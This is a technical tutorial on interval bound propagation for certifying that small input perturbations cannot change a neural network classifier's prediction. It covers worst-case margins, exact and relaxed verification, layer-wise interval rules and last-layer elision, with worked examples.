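# Interval bound propagation as a fast bound on a classifier's worst-case margin

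## What is the worst-case margin, and why is it hard to compute?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter the class a neural network assigns to it. It replaces each value inside the network with a lower and an upper bound that hold for every change an attacker may make. The bounds at the output then give an upper bound on how far any wrong class's score could exceed the right one's. If this upper bound is below zero for every wrong class, no attack works. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. However, the upper bound can be far above the true worst-case value.

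People want such proofs because changes too small for a person to notice can flip an ordinary image classifier's answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) also cites work in which light vandalism to a stop sign could make a vehicle miss it. Testing against known attacks has been an unreliable safeguard. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points to several defences that looked successful when published but later failed against a new kind of attack.

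### The classifier and the attacker

A feed-forward classifier sends its input through a fixed sequence of layers. An affine layer takes a vector $z$ and computes $Wz + b$, where the weight matrix $W$ and the bias $b$ are learned in training. Convolutions, the usual layers for images, are affine layers whose matrix has many zeros and repeated entries. A simple nonlinear function separates consecutive affine layers, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Each ReLU is either on, passing a positive input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero.

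The last affine layer outputs $K$ numbers called logits, one per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax preserves their order, so a proof about the prediction only needs to consider the logits.

The attacker starts from an input $x_0$ and may move each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. The allowed inputs form the set

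$$B = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

where the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ lets the attacker shift every pixel at once by a tenth of the full range. Although the literature calls $B$ a ball, it has the shape of a cube: each pixel has its own interval, and its choice within that interval does not restrict any other pixel.

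An untargeted attacker is content with any wrong answer. A targeted attacker picks one wrong class $t$ and tries to lift its logit above that of the true class $y$. The attack margin measures how far this has gone:

$$m_t(x) = z_t(x) - z_y(x) = c^\top z(x), \qquad c = e_t - e_y.$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so $c$ simply picks out two logits and subtracts them. The attack succeeds when the margin is above zero. The worst-case margin for target $t$ is the largest value within the attacker's reach,

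$$m_t^* = \max_{x \in B} \, c^\top z(x).$$

Safety against all attacks reduces to these targeted problems. Suppose some $x$ in $B$ fools the network. Then the network predicts some wrong class, that class has a higher logit than $y$, and $x$ is a successful attack on that class. Conversely, if $m_t(x)$ is above zero for even one $t$, the true class no longer has the highest logit and the prediction is wrong, even if a third class ends up on top. In symbols, the order of the two maxima does not matter:

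$$\max_{x \in B} \max_{t \ne y} m_t(x) = \max_{t \ne y} m_t^*.$$

A classifier with $K$ classes thus requires solving $K-1$ separate problems per image, or nine for a ten-class digit classifier. If all the worst-case margins are negative, the input is safe from both targeted and untargeted attacks. A margin of exactly zero means that two logits are tied, so it is safer to require a strict inequality.

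Some papers use the opposite sign for the margin, which is equivalent. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) minimises the true logit minus the target logit, so its method gives a lower bound, which must be positive to certify robustness.

### Searching for the maximum

The objective $c^\top z$ is linear in the logits, but the logits depend on $x$ through all the ReLUs, so the margin is a piecewise linear function of $x$ with many separate local maxima. Checking every corner of the cube could miss the largest one, because it can lie in the interior. It would also be infeasible, because the cube for a 28-by-28 image has $2^{784}$ corners.

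The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of $B$, computes the direction that increases the margin (or a training loss that grows with it), and takes a small step that way. It then moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to the ball's edge. After many such steps, it restarts from another random point, and it keeps the best result from all the runs.

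A made-up network with one input shows how this can go wrong. Let $x_0 = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$, let the true logit be constant at 1.5, and let the target logit be $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. The margin is

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - 1.5.$$

A search that starts to the left of zero climbs to $x = -1$, where the margin is −0.5, and stays there. The margin is flat between 0 and 0.5, so a search that starts there never moves. Only a start to the right of 0.5 leads to $x = 1$, where the margin is +0.5 and the attack succeeds. Three in four random starts fail, and ten random starts all fail about 6% of the time. In hundreds of dimensions, the region of successful starts may be a far smaller share of the ball.

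Gowal and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on an image of a handwritten eight, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, using 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the strongest perturbation they found as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found a perturbation that the network classified as a two. This single image was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often PGD misses. But Tjeng and colleagues report that their exact method found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack on every type of network they tried, for both handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

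Search gives a lower bound on $m_t^*$, because any $x$ it visits satisfies $m_t(x) \le m_t^*$. If the value found is above zero, the perturbation that produced it shows that the network is vulnerable. If the value is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because search may have missed a perturbation with a margin above zero.

### Solving it exactly

An exact method has to account for every peak. It can do this by considering each on/off pattern of the ReLUs separately. If we fix whether each ReLU is on or off, every layer is affine, so the margin is a linear function of $x$, and the conditions that keep each ReLU in its assigned state are linear inequalities. Maximizing the margin under these constraints is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The one-input example has four on/off patterns. One is impossible, because no $x$ is both below 0 and above 0.5. The other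 three have maxima of −0.5, −1.5 and +0.5, so the worst-case margin is the largest of these, 0.5.

The worst-case margin is hard to compute exactly because a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ activation patterns, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Exact solvers avoid checking most of these patterns individually. Many ReLUs cannot change state anywhere in the ball, and the mixed-integer solvers used by Tjeng and colleagues represent the state of each remaining ReLU with a variable equal to 0 or 1, and can discard whole groups of patterns together. Still, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and there is good reason to expect that no method will avoid this.

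The underlying question is whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that this question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. A fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the original proof and repaired them, so the result still holds.

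The first half has to show that a "yes" answer has a short proof. Katz and colleagues used the attacking input itself as the proof, but an input is a vector of real numbers, and they didn't show that it can be written down in a reasonable amount of space. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU and reduces the check to a linear program. The problem therefore becomes easy if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs rather than from the layers or inputs by themselves.

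The second half turns a known hard problem into a question about networks. The problem is 3-SAT: given $n$ clauses, each joining three literals (variables or their negations) by "or", can one choose true or false for each variable so that all the clauses hold? Write true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of $x$ is $1 - x$, and a single ReLU can represent a clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

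This equals 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. An attacker can also choose fractions, however, and something has to rule them out. The extra units that Katz and colleagues added for this purpose did not do so, because every input between 0 and 1 passed their test. (They later published a repair of their own.) Sälzer and Lange replaced them with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

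which is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and negative everywhere between.

We can build a worst-case margin from these parts. Let the target logit be the sum of all the clause units and all the 0/1 units, let the true logit be the constant $n$, and let every input range over $[0, 1]$, which is an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius ½ around the point with all coordinates ½. No clause unit exceeds 1 and no 0/1 unit exceeds 0, so the margin cannot rise above zero. It reaches zero exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. A method that always computed the worst-case margin quickly could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. This network has only one hidden layer, so the hardness doesn't depend on depth, which agrees with Sälzer and Lange's finding that the problem remains hard for networks with one layer and one output.

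NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on a prototype collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one test point, proving that no perturbation changes the network's advice took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at a radius of 0.1. A larger radius lets more ReLUs switch between active and inactive, which probably explains most of the increase. An image classifier can have hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, and a test set has thousands of images.

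### Bounding it from above

The remaining option is to give up the exact value and compute a number that is certainly no smaller. Wong and Kolter describe the idea in terms of sets. The logits that the attacker can reach form a complicated, non-convex region. Enclose it in a larger region of simpler shape, and maximise the margin over that. The result $\overline{m}_t$ sits on the other side of the truth from the result of a search:

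$$m_t(x_{\mathrm{PGD}}) \le m_t^* \le \overline{m}_t.$$

If $\overline{m}_t$ is negative, so is $m_t^*$, and the proof for target $t$ is complete. A method that computes $\overline{m}_t$ is called a relaxation because it drops some of the constraints that relate the values in the network to each other.

In the one-input example, the crudest relaxation bounds each ReLU separately. The first term is at most 1 and the second at most 2, so the margin is at most 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5. The true maximum is 0.5. The bound is loose because the first term peaks at $x = -1$ and the second at $x = 1$, so no input maximizes both. Raising the true logit to 2.5 lowers the worst-case margin to −0.5, so no attack exists, but the bound is still +0.5 and cannot prove this. With a true logit of 3.5, the bound falls to −0.5, which proves that no attack exists.

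The methods differ in soundness and completeness, two terms from program verification. A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, a condition that Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require of all formal methods. It is complete if, given enough time, it also certifies every input that is in fact safe. Exact solvers are both sound and complete. Relaxations are sound but incomplete, so they certify only some of the safe inputs and leave the rest undecided. A verifier that ran PGD and declared the input safe whenever the search failed would be unsound, as the eight that became a two shows. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided, as Tjeng and colleagues note.

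Relaxations range from linear programs, which keep some of the links between values, to plain intervals, which keep none. Interval arithmetic goes back at least to rules that Rosalind Cicely Young published in 1931, and Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) established it as a way to track rounding errors. From the late 1970s it was also used in program analysis, as part of Patrick and Radhia Cousot's theory of approximation, abstract interpretation. By 2017 it was also used inside exact solvers for neural network verification, where Cheng and colleagues used it to bound the values that reach each ReLU.

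## How are intervals carried through the hidden layers?

Interval bound propagation moves through the network one layer at a time, turning the limits on each layer's inputs into limits on its outputs. Each kind of layer needs its own rule, but the rules are short. A made-up network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the main ones:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

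The attacker starts from $x_0 = (0.6, 0.2)$, and the perturbation radius is $\epsilon = 0.1$.

### The input box

The $\ell_\infty$ ball is already a box, so each coordinate has its own limits, here $x_0 - \epsilon$ and $x_0 + \epsilon$. In the example, $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

Pixels also have a valid range, usually 0 to 1. If the attacker has to submit a valid image, we can clip the limits to that range:

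$$l = \max(x_0 - \epsilon,\, 0), \qquad u = \min(x_0 + \epsilon,\, 1).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, clipping gives a black pixel the interval [0, 0.1] instead of [−0.1, 0.1]. Most pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are black background, so clipping halves most of the input intervals. It also moves the midpoint of the interval away from $x_0$, but the rules below don't require $x_0$ to be in the middle. Some implementations skip clipping, including the code in the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*. The result is still sound because the larger box contains the clipped one, but the proof also has to cover images with invalid pixel values.

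### Affine layers

One output of an affine layer is $z'_i = \sum_j W_{ij} z_j + b_i$. It is largest when each $z_j$ is at its upper limit if the weight $W_{ij}$ is positive and at its lower limit if the weight is negative. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so $z_j$ can take all these values at once, and the result is the exact maximum over the box. Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the minimum.

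Let $W_+$ be the matrix $W$ with its negative entries replaced by zeros, and $W_-$ the matrix $W$ with its positive entries replaced by zeros. Then the new limits are

$$u' = W_+ u + W_- l + b, \qquad l' = W_+ l + W_- u + b.$$

In the example, both weights in $x_1 + x_2$ are positive, so its lower limit is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and its upper limit is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. In $x_1 - x_2$, the weight on $x_2$ is negative, so the lower limit uses the largest value of $x_2$, giving 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the upper limit uses the smallest, giving 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

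Gowal and colleagues use a cheaper version of the same rule. They describe each interval by its centre $\mu = (l + u)/2$ and its half-width $r = (u - l)/2$, so that $l = \mu - r$ and $u = \mu + r$. Substituting these into the formula for the upper limit gives

$$u' = W_+(\mu + r) + W_-(\mu - r) + b = (W_+ + W_-)\mu + (W_+ - W_-)r + b.$$

The sum $W_+ + W_-$ is just $W$. The difference $W_+ - W_-$ is $|W|$, the matrix of absolute values, because subtracting the negative entries makes them positive. The upper limit is therefore $W\mu + b + |W|r$, and the same substitution gives $W\mu + b - |W|r$ for the lower limit. So the two versions agree, and the rule for the centre and half-width is

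$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

In the example, the input centres are (0.6, 0.2) and the half-widths are (0.1, 0.1). The new centres are 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and both half-widths are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. This gives [0.6, 1.0] and [0.2, 0.6], as before.

The centre goes through the layer as an ordinary input would. The bias moves the interval without widening it, and the weights affect the half-width only through their absolute values. Because $|W|$ has no negative entries, the terms summed to give the half-width cannot cancel, which is one reason intervals tend to grow with depth.

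The version with limits needs four matrix products, $W_+u$, $W_-l$, $W_+l$ and $W_-u$, while the version with centres needs only two, $W\mu$ and $|W|r$. The many zeros in $W_+$ and $W_-$ don't reduce the computation, because standard matrix routines multiply by them anyway. Converting between the two descriptions takes only a few operations per coordinate, a small overhead that Gowal and colleagues judge worthwhile.

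### Activation functions

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows. If $l \le z \le u$, then

$$\sigma(l) \le \sigma(z) \le \sigma(u)$$

for any such function $\sigma$, so we can apply the function to the two limits separately. For a decreasing function, the limits swap places. A function that falls and then rises, such as the square, needs an extra check, because its minimum may lie inside the interval.

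For a ReLU there are three cases. If the lower limit is at least zero, the unit is on for every allowed input, and the interval passes through unchanged. If the upper limit is zero or less, the unit is always off, and its output interval is [0, 0]. If the interval contains both negative and positive values, the ReLU is unstable: some values in the interval turn it on and others turn it off. Its output interval is then $[0, u]$. Both intervals in the example lie above zero, so neither ReLU is unstable. The hidden intervals of the example network are therefore

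$$h_1 \in [0.6, 1.0], \qquad h_2 \in [0.2, 0.6].$$

The activation step needs the interval's limits rather than its centre and half-width. For example, a ReLU maps the input interval [−1, 3], with centre 1 and half-width 2, to [0, 3], with centre 1.5 and half-width 1.5. Applying the ReLU to the old centre would give 1 instead of 1.5. An efficient program therefore switches between the two forms, using centres and half-widths for the affine layers and limits for the activations.

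### Other common layers

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) treats it as an affine layer in which each output has $k^2 c$ inputs, where the kernel is $k$ by $k$ and the image has $c$ channels. A program can avoid writing out the full matrix by running the ordinary convolution on the centres, then again on the half-widths with the absolute values of the kernel weights and no bias. If the layer pads the edges of the image with zeros, the padding has half-width zero, since the attacker cannot change it.

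Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each value:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z - m}{s} + \beta.$$

Here $m$ is a mean, $s$ is a standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. At test time, $m$ and $s$ are constants saved from training, so this is an affine layer with one weight per coordinate. We apply the formula to the centre and multiply the half-width by $|\gamma|/s$. Applying this layer separately gives the same interval as first combining it with the preceding affine layer, because each of its outputs depends on only one input. During training, $m$ and $s$ usually come from the current batch of images, so perturbing the images would also change $m$ and $s$. Shi and colleagues avoid this by computing $m$ and $s$ from the unperturbed images.

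Max pooling outputs the largest value in a small group. Raising any member never lowers the output, so the output's lower limit is the largest of the members' lower limits, and its upper limit is the largest of their upper limits. For the intervals [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 0.55], the result is [0.5, 0.6].

A residual connection adds an earlier value $z$ to the output $g(z)$ of the layers that follow it. The interval for the sum runs from the total of the two lower limits to the total of the two upper limits. Albarghouthi proves this rule by adding the inequalities for the two terms. The rule would be exact if the terms could vary independently, but both depend on $z$, so the true range of the sum may be smaller.

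Some networks also multiply two values that both depend on the input, as in the gates of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text one word at a time, and the attention layers of many language models. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) derived rules for these operations in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. The extreme values of a product occur at the ends of the intervals, so its bounds are the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. Attention also uses softmax inside the network, where it cannot be ignored as it can be at the output. A softmax output is largest when its own input is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

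### Why the limits hold for every allowed input

Each rule is sound by itself: if the inputs to a layer lie inside their intervals, the outputs lie inside the new intervals. The proof for the whole network is an induction over the layers. Let $z_k(x)$ be the vector of values after layer $k$ when the network's input is $x$, let $h_k$ be the function that layer $k$ computes, and let $l_k$ and $u_k$ be the limits that the rules produce. The claim is that

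$$l_k \le z_k(x) \le u_k \quad \text{for every allowed } x \text{ and every layer } k,$$

where the inequalities apply to each coordinate.

For $k = 0$, the claim holds because $z_0(x) = x$ and the input box contains every input the attacker may choose. Now suppose it holds for layer $k - 1$, and take any allowed $x$. Then $z_{k-1}(x)$ lies in the box between $l_{k-1}$ and $u_{k-1}$. The rule for layer $k$ is sound for every point of that box, so $z_k(x) = h_k(z_{k-1}(x))$ lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$. By induction, the claim holds for all layers.

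The same proof works for networks with residual connections, where the layers do not form a single chain. We list the operations so that each one comes after all of its inputs, and then go through the list in order. To add a new kind of layer, we only need a sound rule for it.

The box can also contain values that no allowed input produces. In the example, each hidden unit can reach its upper limit, but no allowed input takes both to their limits at once. Reaching the corner $h_1 = 1.0$, $h_2 = 0.6$ would require $x_1 + x_2 = 1.0$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 0.6$, so $x_1$ would have to be 0.8, but the attacker cannot raise $x_1$ above 0.7.

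### What one pass costs

An ordinary pass multiplies one vector by $W$ at each affine layer. An interval pass multiplies two, the centres by $W$ and the half-widths by $|W|$, so it needs roughly the computation of two ordinary passes. The remaining steps, such as applying the activations, need little computation in comparison.

Interval propagation uses no search or outside solver, and its operations are the same for every image, so a graphics processor can handle a whole batch at once. Without clipping, every input half-width is $\epsilon$, so the half-widths after the first affine layer are $\epsilon|W|\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. These are the same for every image, so calculating them once for the whole batch saves a little more computation.

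Tighter methods usually do separate work for each hidden neuron whose limits they compute. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) describes a method that solves one linear program for each neuron's lower limit and another for its upper limit. The number of programs therefore grows with the number of neurons, which can run into the millions. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 230,000 hidden neurons, so this method would need up to 460,000 linear programs for a single image.

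Some intermediate methods use no solver but trace each layer's limits all the way back to the input. Roth says their running time grows with the square of the number of layers, while that of interval propagation grows in proportion to the number of layers. In a ten-layer network, tracing every layer back takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 layer steps, compared with ten for intervals. Each step also takes more computation, because it carries a linear function of earlier values for each neuron instead of two numbers.

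Speed matters most in training, where the weights keep changing and the limits have to be recomputed for each new batch. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) still use the rules of Gowal and colleagues unchanged, and write that interval propagation is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for training certifiable networks.

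### Other sets of perturbations

Only the start of the calculation depends on what the attacker may do. Suppose the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$, so the allowed inputs form an $\ell_2$ ball. Putting a box around this ball and proceeding as before would allow every coordinate to change by $\epsilon$ at once, because the box is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of the same radius.

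It is better to bound the first affine layer directly. Let $w$ be the row of weights for one of its outputs, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$w^\top \delta \le \|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \|w\|_2,$$

and the attacker can reach this value by moving in the direction of $w$. The output's interval therefore has centre $w^\top x_0 + b$ and half-width $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. In the example network, both rows have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the half-widths are about 0.14 instead of 0.2. The hidden intervals shrink to about [0.66, 0.94] and [0.26, 0.54]. The difference can be much larger with more inputs: for a row of 784 weights of equal size, the box gives an interval 28 times as wide, since $\sqrt{784} = 28$.

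For an $\ell_p$ ball, Roth gives the half-width as $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. For $p = \infty$, the dual is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and the formula reduces to the rule for boxes. After the first affine layer, the network's values are in a box again, so the remaining layers use the ordinary rules.

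Text needs a different input step, because an attacker changes whole words. Language models represent each word as a vector called an embedding. Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in a film review with any word from a list of similar ones. A typical review had about $10^{31}$ possible versions, too many to check. For each word position, they took the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the allowed words. If a word and its two substitutes have embeddings (0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.8), the box is [0.2, 0.6] in the first coordinate and [0.7, 0.9] in the second. Most points in this box do not correspond to any word, so the limits are looser, but they are still sound.

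These boxes allow changes at all positions simultaneously, so they suit an attacker who may change every word better than one who may make only a few substitutions. For the more limited attacker, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) use a smaller set in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. If up to $n$ words or characters may change, they take the change that each possible single substitution makes to the embeddings, multiply it by $n$, and add it to the original embeddings. The resulting points and the original are the corners of their set. A text with $n$ substitutions is the average of $n$ of these corners, and a text with fewer is an average that also includes the original, so both lie inside the set.

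Each output of an affine layer is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so its largest and smallest values over this set occur at corners. Huang and colleagues therefore pass each corner through the first affine layer and record the minimum and maximum of every output. The number of corners is the number of single substitutions plus one, so it does not grow when the attacker is allowed more changes.

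## How does the last layer turn hidden intervals into a margin bound?

The last hidden vector $h$ lies in the box between $l$ and $u$, and the final affine layer maps it to the logits $z = Wh + b$. We need an upper bound on the attack margin $c^\top z = z_t - z_y$. One option is to apply the affine rule once more to get an interval for each logit, then subtract the lower end of the true logit's interval from the upper end of the target logit's. This bound is sound, but combining the subtraction with the last layer before bounding the logits gives one that is never higher and usually lower. Gowal and colleagues call this merging step elision of the last layer.

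### Merging the last layer

Substituting $z = Wh + b$ into the margin gives

$$c^\top z = c^\top (Wh + b) = c'^\top h + d', \qquad c' = W^\top c, \quad d' = c^\top b.$$

Since $c$ has a 1 at the target class, a −1 at the true class and zeros elsewhere, the new weights are differences between two rows of $W$:

$$c'_j = W_{tj} - W_{yj}, \qquad d' = b_t - b_y.$$

Raising hidden unit $j$ by one changes the margin by $c'_j$. The logits no longer appear, and the margin is now a single output of an affine layer with input $h$.

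The rule for affine layers therefore gives its upper limit, taking $u_j$ where $c'_j$ is positive and $l_j$ where it is negative. This is the margin bound:

$$\overline{m}_t = \max(c', 0)^\top u + \min(c', 0)^\top l + d',$$

where the maximum and minimum apply to each coordinate. With the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of the hidden box, the same bound is

$$\overline{m}_t = c'^\top \mu + |c'|^\top r + d'.$$

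In this second form, the bound is the attack margin at the centre of the hidden box, $c'^\top \mu + d'$, plus the most that the margin can increase from there within the box, $|c'|^\top r$. The bound is negative only if the true class leads at the centre by more than $|c'|^\top r$.

The derivation works for any linear function of the logits. Gowal and colleagues state the problem as proving $c^\top z + d \le 0$ for a chosen vector $c$ and number $d$. Adding $d$ changes only the constant, which becomes $d' = c^\top b + d$. With $c = e_t - e_y$ and $d = 0.2$, the goal is to prove that the true logit is always at least 0.2 above the target logit.

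### Exact over the box, but not over the attacker's choices

The closed form is the exact maximum over the box, so no smaller number is a valid bound for the whole box. As with any affine layer, each term $c'_j h_j$ is largest at the limit we chose for it, and the corner that combines these limits belongs to the box.

However, the attacker chooses $x$, and $h$ follows from it. Let $R$ be the set of hidden vectors that the allowed inputs produce. The propagation rules guarantee that $R$ lies inside the box, so

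$$m_t^* = \max_{h \in R} \,(c'^\top h + d') \;\le\; \max_{l \le h \le u} (c'^\top h + d') = \overline{m}_t.$$

The two sides are equal exactly when some allowed input produces a hidden vector that maximises the margin over the box.

The example network from the previous section shows both outcomes. Its hidden intervals are $h_1 \in [0.6, 1.0]$ and $h_2 \in [0.2, 0.6]$. We now add a last layer with three classes, where A is the true class:

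$$z_A = 2h_1 + h_2, \qquad z_B = 2h_1 - h_2, \qquad z_C = 3h_2 + 0.1.$$

The original input gives $h = (0.8, 0.4)$ and logits of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3, so the network correctly predicts A. The two attack margins are

$$z_B - z_A = -2h_2, \qquad z_C - z_A = -2h_1 + 2h_2 + 0.1.$$

For B, the maximum is at $h_2 = 0.2$, which gives a margin bound of −0.4. For C, it is at $h_1 = 0.6$ and $h_2 = 0.6$, which gives −1.2 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.1. The second form also gives 0.1 for C. At the centre, C's score is 0.7 below A's, and the half-widths of 0.2 allow the difference to rise by (2 + 2) × 0.2 = 0.8. At this radius, B therefore cannot score higher than A, but the bound does not settle whether C can.

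The bound for B is exact, because the allowed input $x = (0.5, 0.3)$ produces $h_2 = 0.2$. To reach the bound for C, an attacker would need $x_1 + x_2 = 0.6$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 0.6$, which requires $x_2 = 0$, but $x_2$ cannot go below 0.1. Both ReLUs are on for every allowed input, so the margin for C is $0.1 - 4x_2$, and its true maximum is −0.3. No attack can make C win, but the interval bound cannot prove this because it is 0.1, which is 0.4 above the true maximum and greater than zero.

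### What bounding each logit separately loses

Suppose we had computed an interval for each logit instead. The affine rule gives

$$z_A \in [1.4, 2.6], \qquad z_B \in [0.6, 1.8], \qquad z_C \in [0.7, 1.9].$$

Subtracting the lowest value of $z_A$ from the highest value of each target logit gives 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 for B and 1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5 for C. Both are positive, so this method cannot rule out B either.

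The bound for B is so much worse because it combines two incompatible values of $h_1$. The logit $z_B$ reaches 1.8 only when $h_1 = 1.0$, and $z_A$ falls to 1.4 only when $h_1 = 0.6$. Since $h_1$ adds the same amount to both logits, it has no effect on the margin between A and B, and merging cancels it before the intervals are applied.

We can work out the loss for any last layer. Write $w_t$ and $w_y$ for the rows of $W$ that belong to the target and the true class. The highest target logit minus the lowest true logit is

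$$(w_t^\top \mu + b_t + |w_t|^\top r) - (w_y^\top \mu + b_y - |w_y|^\top r) = c'^\top \mu + d' + (|w_t| + |w_y|)^\top r.$$

The merged bound has the same centre, but its half-width is $|w_t - w_y|^\top r$. The difference between the two bounds is therefore

$$\sum_j \big(|W_{tj}| + |W_{yj}| - |W_{tj} - W_{yj}|\big)\, r_j.$$

If the two weights on unit $j$ have opposite signs, or one of them is zero, then $|W_{tj} - W_{yj}| = |W_{tj}| + |W_{yj}|$ and the term vanishes. In that case, the value of $h_j$ that is best for the target is also worst for the true class, so the separate intervals make no impossible assumption about it. If the weights have the same sign, $|W_{tj} - W_{yj}|$ is the larger absolute value minus the smaller one, and twice the smaller one is left over. So

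$$\text{gap} = 2 \sum_{j \,:\, W_{tj} W_{yj} > 0} \min\big(|W_{tj}|, |W_{yj}|\big)\, r_j.$$

In the example, B and A both have weight 2 on $h_1$ and weights of opposite sign on $h_2$, so the gap is 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, the difference between 0.4 and −0.4. C and A share a sign only on $h_2$, where their weights are 3 and 1, so the gap is 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.1.

No term in the gap is negative, so merging never makes the bound worse. It tightens the bound unless every unit that the two classes weight with the same sign has a half-width of zero. This exception rarely holds for all pairs of classes at once, because if three classes have non-zero weights on a unit, at least two of those weights share a sign. If the entries of $w_t$ and $w_y$ are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the average of $|W_{tj} - W_{yj}|$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ times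 the average of $|W_{tj}| + |W_{yj}|$, so merging reduces the half-width of the margin by about 29%. The rows of a trained network are not random, so the reduction can be larger or smaller.

Separate bounds also depend on a feature of the weights that doesn't affect the predictions. Adding $5h_1$ to all three logits in the example leaves every margin unchanged, and the merged bounds stay at −0.4 and 0.1, but the separate bounds each rise by 2.0, to 2.4 and 2.5. Subtracting the true logit from all the logits also leaves the margins unchanged. The true logit is then always zero, and the separate bounds equal the merged ones.

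### Why the difference matters more than the logits

If we treat the subtraction $c^\top z$ as another affine layer and apply the interval rule to the two layers in turn, the final half-width is $|c|^\top |W|\, r$. If we multiply the layers together first, it is $|c^\top W|\, r$, where positive and negative contributions can cancel before we take the absolute value. A theorem in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) extends this comparison to whole networks of linear layers. Both methods give the same centre, and the half-widths again differ in where we take the absolute value. In an ordinary network, the ReLU between each pair of affine layers prevents us from multiplying them together. We can merge the subtraction because it directly follows the last affine layer.

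We would still need merging even if we knew the exact range of every logit. The ranges don't show which values occur together, so we could fail to certify a safe input. In the example, with both ReLUs on, the true logit is $3x_1 + x_2$, with a minimum of 1.6. The logit of B is $x_1 + 3x_2$, with a maximum of 1.6, and the logit of C is $3x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1$, with a maximum of 1.9. Subtracting these exact limits gives the second column below.

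| Target | Separate logits, from hidden intervals | Separate logits, from exact ranges | Merged last layer | True worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

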